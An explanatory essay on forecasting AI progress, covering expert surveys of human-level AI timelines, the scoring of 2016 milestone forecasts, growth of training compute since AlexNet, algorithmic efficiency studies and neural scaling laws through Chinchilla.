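*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who had published at the same two conferences as the 2016 respondents. In late 2019 and early 2020, 524 of the 2,652 people contacted replied, and 296 of the replies were usable for the forecasts. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, nearly the same date as in the 2016 survey. The new survey required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks rather than every task, so the similar date suggests, if anything, that respondents expected slightly slower progress.

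| Survey | Replies | What machines must do | 50% date | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2017, Walsh (AI experts) | | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 | |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | |
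| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. The survey had a response rate of 15%. It covered six publication venues instead of two, but people from the original two conferences gave very similar answers, so the wider sample does not explain the change.

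The forecast date for HLMI may have stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022 because AI progressed as researchers expected, rather than because they were stubborn. Someone who expected HLMI in 2061 and then saw AI progress as expected should still say 2061. On this reading, researchers as a group found this period unsurprising, even though those years included AlphaGo Zero, BERT and GPT-3.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed at different times from forecasts for HLMI. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, but the HLMI date did not change. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. In 2023, the average date for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Zhang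 and colleagues also found no significant correlation between respondents' milestone dates and their HLMI dates. Researchers apparently do not derive their HLMI dates from their forecasts for particular tasks.

More recent polls use other panels and definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. It defines general AI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

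The headline "by 2050" therefore needs a correction. Multiplying the 80% chance that it happens at all by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, later than the 2047 of the 2023 survey, even though the 2026 definition leaves out physical work. This does not show that AI researchers have become more cautious since 2023, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers, and its question depends on when people will agree.

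### Asking the same people twice

The comparisons so far are between different groups of people. Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AlphaGo Zero and BERT had appeared in the meantime. The change was not statistically significant, and with only 49 people, a fairly large shift in either direction could have gone undetected.

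In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of 264 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) to predict how important AI would be to society in 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

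15% of people raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and the remaining 74% stayed within a point of their earlier forecast. Even in a period of fast progress, then, opinion rose only slightly. The question was about AI's importance, however, so a higher forecast doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects HLMI sooner.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of HLMI, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked these in February 2023. The survey had defined a task as "feasible" when a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year if it tried. Levermore could see only what laboratories had published, so he allowed them a year to complete a feasible task and tested the forecasts for the first five and a half years after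 the survey.

The median respondent had given eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of happening by then. Four of the eight had happened: grouping unfamiliar objects, learning to sort long lists, answering factual questions from the internet and winning at poker. The four that had not happened were beating the best players of StarCraft and of Angry Birds, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and folding laundry. Six more milestones had happened early, including transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs. In total, 10 milestones had happened, compared with the roughly nine that respondents had expected.

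Levermore graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The median respondent gave Python programs a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore rounded down between such points, so he treated the forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. The programs arrived, so the squared gap is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. For StarCraft the forecast was 50% and the event did not happen, which gives (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. His table of medians and outcomes yields the full calculation:

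| Forecast | Outcome | Milestones | Squared gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not reached | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Reached | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | Not reached | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 50% | Reached | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | Reached | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 32 | | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125, so the table supports a figure of 0.21, although another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives 0.19. Levermore worried that his rounding was unfair to the experts, but it made little difference, since drawing straight lines between their three points gives 0.22.

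Levermore judged this a fairly good result. The respondents would have scored worse if they had put every date one and a half times as far away (0.27) or closer by the same factor (0.29). They had the general pace about right but were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who expected nine successes, and therefore gave each of the 32 milestones the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the panel. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, but this single shuffle makes the panel look more discerning than it was, because the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

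The score also depends heavily on a few verdicts. Three months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore counted high marks for a school history essay as not yet achieved. He also counted beating professionals at all Atari games as not achieved, though Zhang and colleagues credit DeepMind's Agent57 with doing so in 2020. The panel had given each milestone a 10% chance, as rounded by Levermore. Changing either verdict raises the score to 0.24, and changing both raises it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Either change would mean that progress had been faster than the panel expected.

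### Scott Alexander's reading

Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, looked at the same 32 milestones and at first thought the 2016 panel had got them "just right". By his count, the panel was too early on six and too late on six. Its date for school essays, 2023, was the year in which he judged that AI could write them. He changed his mind after looking at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions word for word with mostly new respondents.

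The 2022 panel expected AI to be able to win at poker in 2027, though the program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. The panel's predicted order of milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. If "hard but possible" always means six years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the event happens in 2023, the first group will be off by one year and the second by five, although both used the same rule. Respondents with a fixed view of the future would have given the same dates in both surveys, while respondents following the rule would have pushed their dates back by six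 years. The median milestone was pushed back by three years, halfway between the two.

This is a plausible account of the shorter forecasts, but Alexander's evidence has several weaknesses:

- **The perfect hit on essays depends on the wording.** He used only the answers of people who named a year for each probability. Combining both wordings, as Grace and colleagues did, gives 2026. Only 42 people considered that milestone at all, so the 2023 date comes from about 20.
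- **The 2022 panel could not yet have been late.** Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than it expected and none that came later. But its earliest median date was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. His better evidence is that the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon.
- **His verdicts vary.** Making new video from a different angle and transcribing speech count as achieved in his table for 2016 but not in his table for 2022. Respondents who put poker in the future may also simply have set a higher standard than his judges.
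- **HLMI does not fit the rule.** Its date stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022, so its distance shrank from 45 years to 38.

Among the longest forecasts, the date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037 between 2016 and 2022, and the date for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 to 2027. Respondents had evidently noticed that AI was getting better at mathematics, but they still underestimated the change. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each, by 2050. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

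Forecasts from 2025 were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reported that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The median expert thought it more likely than not, which was right, though the 15-year deadline suggests that few expected an answer the next year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters or the public.

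Alexander still preferred the experts' dates to saying only "we don't know", because he reasoned that people tend to take that answer as support for whatever they already believe. He concluded in 2023 that society should plan for AI to match all human abilities within 10 to 40 years, with a wide margin on either side.

### What made the dates move

The large shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys has several possible causes. The most obvious is the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and the first versions of Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between the two surveys. The same months also brought two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves toward regulation in several countries. Researchers may have responded to what the models could do, to the public argument about them, or to colleagues who were changing their minds. These influences cannot be separated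 using the survey answers, because respondents were not asked why they chose their dates.

The surveys show no visible shift toward earlier dates after AlexNet or AlphaGo. Researchers surveyed after AlphaGo's victory gave later dates than those surveyed in 2012 and 2013, though they were answering a harder question. This does not prove that the match had no effect, because nobody had asked the same researchers in February 2016, just before it, and without the match they might have given a later date still, such as 2070.

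A survey's combined forecast can also change because different people reply. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia gave a date 44 years earlier than those educated in North America. If a tenth of the sample had moved from the North American group to the Asian group, the combined date would have been very roughly four years earlier without anyone revising a forecast. A shift of 13 years in one year is too large for that explanation alone, but a shift of one or two years, like those between 2016 and 2022, is very weak evidence that respondents changed their minds.

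To isolate a milestone's effect on forecasts, researchers would have to question the same people shortly before and after it, and also question others who had not yet heard the news. Nobody did this for any milestone of the 2010s. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel could come close if it repeated its questions often enough.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if there had been half as much of any one of five inputs. On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less research effort or less improvement in algorithms would have slowed it least. Their answers varied widely, and they considered all five inputs important.

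## The growth of training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Outsiders can measure computing more easily than the other inputs the 2023 survey asked about. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, growing more than 300,000-fold. Some readers took the figure as a sign that very capable AI was near, and others thought the growth would soon become unaffordable. The growth had just stalled, and it was slower when it resumed.

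### How OpenAI counted operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the full text of the analysis, works out AlexNet's total in two ways. The first starts from the network's design. Passing one image through AlexNet takes 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, so the count doubles. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the two together triple it. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

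0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 = 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

The second way starts from the hardware. OpenAI assumed that Krizhevsky's two graphics cards averaged a third of their top speed, 1.58 trillion operations a second, over 5.5 days (475,200 seconds):

2 × 1.58 trillion × 475,200 × 0.33 = 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure for AlphaGo Zero equivalent to 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about 330,000 times AlexNet's total. Growth of 300,000-fold is slightly more than 18 doublings, which would take 62 months at 3.4 months each. The two systems appeared about 60 months apart. OpenAI hoped its estimates were right to within a factor of two or three. If one of the two totals were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.0 and 3.6 months.

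Training compute grew far more slowly before 2012. OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years in that earlier period, close to Moore's law, although the older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Better chips explain part of the faster growth after 2012, but most of it came from researchers who learned to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large results needed one to eight GPUs until 2014, and 10 to 100 by 2016.

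### What the trend implied for 2026

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", and that it could last several more years. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, made a firmer forecast. Carey quotes him telling a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware.

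Brockman's forecast was for mid-2023. By then, doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero would have produced a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, so OpenAI's hardware method gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Brockman's forecast was roughly 10,000 times too high.

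The gap has since widened. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the training compute of AI models, and Our World in Data charts its estimates. As of December 2026, the highest is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, 107 months after AlphaGo Zero. At the old rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would have doubled 31.5 times in that period, growing about 3 billion-fold to 4.8 × 10³² operations, about 500,000 times the estimate for Astra.

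Uncertainty about how much compute Astra used cannot explain why the extrapolation is so far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, with 90% confidence. Even if Astra used 31 times as much compute as estimated, the extrapolation would still be 16,000 times too high.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Brockman called Astra's training OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Astra used about 1.9 billion times as much compute as AlexNet. The number of chips grew 50,000-fold, and faster chips and longer training multiplied compute by about another 38,000.

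### Whether anyone could pay

Carey had explained within two months why the trend could not last. He used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

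Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. At the time, the largest technology companies each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 factors of ten. A company could therefore keep up with the trend for at most 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US economic output, as the United States once did on the atomic bomb, could do so for five or six years. New chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add about four years, so Carey set the outer limit at ten years.

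Carey was right that the growth would end, and he said it might end well before his limits, but he did not predict how early. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that compute for the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the largest model by then, cost $5 million to $12 million, about what Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had cost. For almost three years, companies did not spend more on a single run, although they had not run out of money.

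Lyzhov estimated that catching up with the trend would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, at a cost of between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. The 100-fold estimate was cautious, because doubling compute every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero would have required a run more than 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's by the start of 2021.

Spending eventually rose, though more slowly than Carey's calculation required. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.8 years.

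Chips as well as money now limit the size of training runs. When OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000, and probably more. The run would occupy about half of the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for experiments and to serve its users. He thought this would be "pretty irresponsible". Astra's training run came close to that size but used newer, faster chips.

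In AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the 3.4-month doubling time was a reason to expect powerful systems sooner, as people were treating it. People already knew how much AI had improved between 2012 and 2018. If compute had grown faster than they thought, then each doubling had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle the forecast, since someone who raises their estimate of future compute and lowers their estimate of its returns may end up expecting the same date as before.

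### First and last points

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues re-estimated the trend in 2022 with a larger set of models and found a doubling time of 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. They estimated the compute of each final training run by the same methods as OpenAI, so the difference came from the choice of models and years. At that rate, compute would have grown about 1,500-fold over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, instead of 300,000-fold.

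The doubling time depends heavily on which two models one compares. The table uses OpenAI's figures for AlexNet and Deep Speech 2 (a speech recognizer from the Chinese company Baidu), Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's for GPT-6 Astra, and 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3.

| First point | Last point | Months | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Deep Speech 2, 2015 | 38 | 50-fold | 6.6 months |
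| Deep Speech 2, 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 22 | 6,000-fold | 1.7 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 60 | 330,000-fold | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | 2-fold | 32 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 76 | 3,000-fold | 6.6 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 167 | 1.9 billion-fold | 5.4 months |

AlphaGo Zero produces both extreme values because few tasks other than self-play could use so much compute in 2017. OpenAI also chose results partly because they used a lot of compute for their time. The appendix to its analysis lists important work that did not, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, on which every leading language model since has built. Training the transformer took about 21,000 times less compute than training AlphaGo Zero, so it would have been a very low point on OpenAI's chart.

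A forecast depends on its starting point even when the growth rate is right. Extending the 5.7-month doubling time of Sevilla and colleagues from AlexNet to September 2026 gives 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about a third of the estimate for Astra. Starting from GPT-3 gives about 3.4 times the estimate, and starting from AlphaGo Zero gives 76 times. A line fitted to many models does not depend on any one of them. The 2022 estimate of the doubling time has held up well, as Our World in Data gives growth of 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010, which is also a doubling time of 5.7 months.

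Language models show a similar effect when considered separately. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that the training compute of the largest language models grew faster until about mid-2020, when it caught up with that of the largest AI systems of any kind, and then slowed to about fivefold growth a year. Extending the earlier rate would have overestimated later growth, because the earlier rate reflected language models catching up.

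The last point in a series can also mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a series of OpenAI's flagship models ending in 2025 would have shown compute falling at the end. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributed this to market pressure, which left OpenAI little time to scale up the later stages of training. Its forecast for GPT-6 was correct. It also pointed out that the figures cover only a model's final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted.

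Recent growth in training compute is harder to track because about half of Epoch AI's notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None are for models from Anthropic, which may need less compute. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models predict text after pretraining. According to a LessWrong commenter (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Anthropic also stated that its leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, about a ninth of the estimate for Astra. A reply notes that the statement covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the strongest could have used more. Either way, the largest known training run is an uncertain guide to how much compute a leading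 model needs.

### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute it took to train a network to classify ImageNet photographs as well as AlexNet did. Between 2012 and 2019 the amount fell by a factor of 44, so algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 16 months. With the methods of 2019, one of AlexNet's two graphics cards could in principle have completed the training in about six hours.

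Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so the cost of matching AlexNet fell by a factor of nearly 500. A forecaster who tracked only the number of operations would have missed the larger part of this improvement.

The measure needs few assumptions, but it covers only one fairly low level of performance. Someone deciding in 2019 whether to build a much larger model needed to know how efficient the new methods were at that size.

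### A network from 1989, retrained

Karpathy ran an experiment in 2022 that shows how methods, data and computing work together. He rebuilt an ancestor of LeNet-5, a network with 9,760 weights that LeCun's group had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip code digits. The original 7,291 training images were apparently lost, so he made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST. He added modern methods one at a time, and separately tried about seven times as many training images.

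| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With a modern error function | 87 |
| And a modern rule for updating the weights | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| And dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |
| 1989 methods, seven times the data | 54 |
| All the modern methods, seven times the data | 24 |

With the modern error function, the network made no mistakes on the training images but slightly more than before on the test images. It was memorizing its small dataset, and most of the later gains came from methods that prevent this.

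Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. Training longer with the old methods and data hardly improved the network, but faster computers made the other changes practical. In the run with 1989 methods and more data, the network trained on about 5 million images, counting repeats, which is 30 times as many as in the original training. That run would have taken three months on the old workstation.

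The gains from methods and data overlap, so there is no single right way to divide the credit. Modern methods removed 50 mistakes with the small dataset and 30 with the large one. More data removed 28 mistakes with the old methods but only 8 with the modern ones. The Shapley value, a common solution from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. This credits methods with removing (50 + 30) ÷ 2 = 40 mistakes and data with removing (28 + 8) ÷ 2 = 18, which add up to the total improvement of 58.

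Karpathy also guessed that the neural networks of 2055 would have the same basic design as those of 2022 but be about ten million times larger. He guessed too that people would rarely train their own and would instead ask a giant general network in English to do the task. It is too early to judge his guess about size, but by late 2026 asking a general model in plain language was already a common way to get such work done, so his date for that change looks decades too late.

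### How fast methods improved

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model in which ImageNet accuracy depends on compute, data and the quality of the methods. They then used Shapley values to divide the overall progress among these factors. Better methods came out roughly as important as more compute. The methods mostly helped researchers get more from a given amount of compute, and did much less to improve their use of data. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months.

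Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 650, and the ends of the interval give factors of about 10 and 2 million. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure falls within that range, so the two studies are compatible. Their figure is much more precise because they asked a narrower question. A forecast that multiplies hardware trends by efficiency trends inherits this uncertainty, and quoting a single doubling time hides it.

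Estimates for language models are higher still. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, applied a similar statistical approach to text and found that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

### A few large inventions

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, removed one algorithmic improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. LSTMs, which read words one at a time and carry a memory forward, were the leading type of language network before the transformer.

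The rest of the 22,000 seems to come from inventions that save more compute the more one uses. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and compared how quickly their errors fell. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a stricter level it needed 29 times as much. The researchers then extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

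| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All the smaller improvements | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many untested inventions could account for it.

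The result conflicts with the idea of a steady rate of algorithmic progress, which Erdil and Besiroglu, as well as Ho and colleagues, use to summarize their findings. The conflict with Erdil and Besiroglu is indirect because they studied images. The result might also help explain why Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate. They measured the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance, which by 2019 was only about 10¹⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that language methods improved only about 20-fold at that scale, less than Moore's law would give over ten years.

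However, the 352-fold figure depends on extending the curves far beyond the biggest network in the scaling experiments, which had 29 million weights. Small errors in the slopes would change the figure a great deal. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the starting point matters as much for efficiency as for compute. They consider a series of transformers in which only the model size changes, and all of them use a technique that gives a constant twofold efficiency gain. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but does not improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

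Forecasters often extend the trends in compute and efficiency separately and then multiply them. This would be a mistake if much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only because models keep growing. In that case, a shortage of chips or power would slow both trends. It could also cause researchers to overlook an invention as important as the transformer, since one that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small test.

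### The price of a better ImageNet score

Neil Thompson, who supervised that study, had earlier made a well-known pessimistic forecast in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). He and three colleagues compared the error rates of published systems with the compute they used, then extrapolated the trend. The best systems' first guesses on ImageNet were then wrong about 11.5% of the time, and the group estimated that reducing this to 5% would cost on the order of $100 billion. They later estimated that halving the error would take more than 500 times as much compute.

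Progress in the early years of deep learning had required a much smaller increase in compute than that. The 152-layer ResNet's first guess was wrong half as often as AlexNet's, and by OpenAI's count its training took only about 21 times as many operations. Part of the gain came from ResNet's shortcut connections, and design improvements like these cannot be predicted from compute alone.

The pessimists' forecasts for ImageNet held up well. As of 2023, the best published systems still got about 8% or 9% of first guesses wrong. But nobody had spent anything like $100 billion trying to lower that error, and reaching 5% might not have meant much because so many of the test's labels were arbitrary. Thompson and his colleagues also concluded more broadly that deep learning was fast becoming too expensive to continue on its current path. Companies instead moved their spending to language models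 and kept increasing it.

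## Scaling laws and the biological anchors forecast

Companies kept paying for larger language models partly because scaling laws let them estimate, before training a model, how well it would predict text. Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined such formulas with estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when AI would transform the world.

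### From more photographs to a formula

By 2017, vision researchers had spent five years fitting larger networks to the same million or so ImageNet photographs. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun and colleagues, 2017) tested what more data would do. Sun's team used a private Google collection that *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes as 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth were unreliable. Pretraining on this collection still raised the detection score on PASCAL VOC 2007 by 5 points over ImageNet pretraining. On COCO, a harder detection benchmark, the gain was larger than researchers had recently achieved by doubling a network's layers. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase in images added about the same number of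 points.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu, found a similar regularity in translation, language modeling, speech recognition and image classification. In each field the error followed a power law, so every doubling of the training data cut it by the same percentage. For example, if the error is proportional to m^(−0.3), where m is the number of training examples, each doubling cuts it by 19%. The exponent differed between fields, and nobody could derive it from theory. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests that this finding was too pessimistic about new designs, at least for gains from compute.

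Someone choosing both a dataset and a network needs a formula that accounts for both. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) proposed one that covered data and model size together. OpenAI's work a few months later changed how companies spent their money.

### Kaplan's laws and GPT-3

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30. At 20%, the loss would be 1.61.

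When nothing else limited the model, doubling its weights cut the loss by 5%, and doubling its data cut it by 6%. Using ten times the compute efficiently cut it by 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, which was surprising because researchers had won ImageNet contests by adding layers.

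Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a laboratory given ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented that May, followed this advice. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Kaplan's team had seen no sign of the trend flattening at the largest scales they tested, though they knew it eventually had to. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. This was a forecasting success because the researchers had published the trend before GPT-3 tested it.

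### The Chinchilla correction

For two years, other laboratories enlarged their models but kept training them on around 300 billion tokens of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this wasted compute. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion.

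The mistake came partly from the schedule that sets the size of training steps. Training usually takes large steps at first and smaller ones near the end, which bring the loss down. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, so a model examined partway through had not yet reached its small steps. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, so the need for text seemed to grow slowly as budgets grew. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million weights.

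Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the runs.

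*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to Hoffmann's results on C4, a collection of web text. The fit gives E = 1.869, A = 521 and B = 1,488, with both exponents equal to 0.3527. DeepMind's older model Gopher had 280 billion weights. Raising that number to the power of 0.3527 gives about 10,900, so Gopher's size penalty is 521 ÷ 10,900 = 0.048. The table compares Gopher with Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with the same compute to test the new rule.

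| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.048 | 0.133 | 2.05 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |

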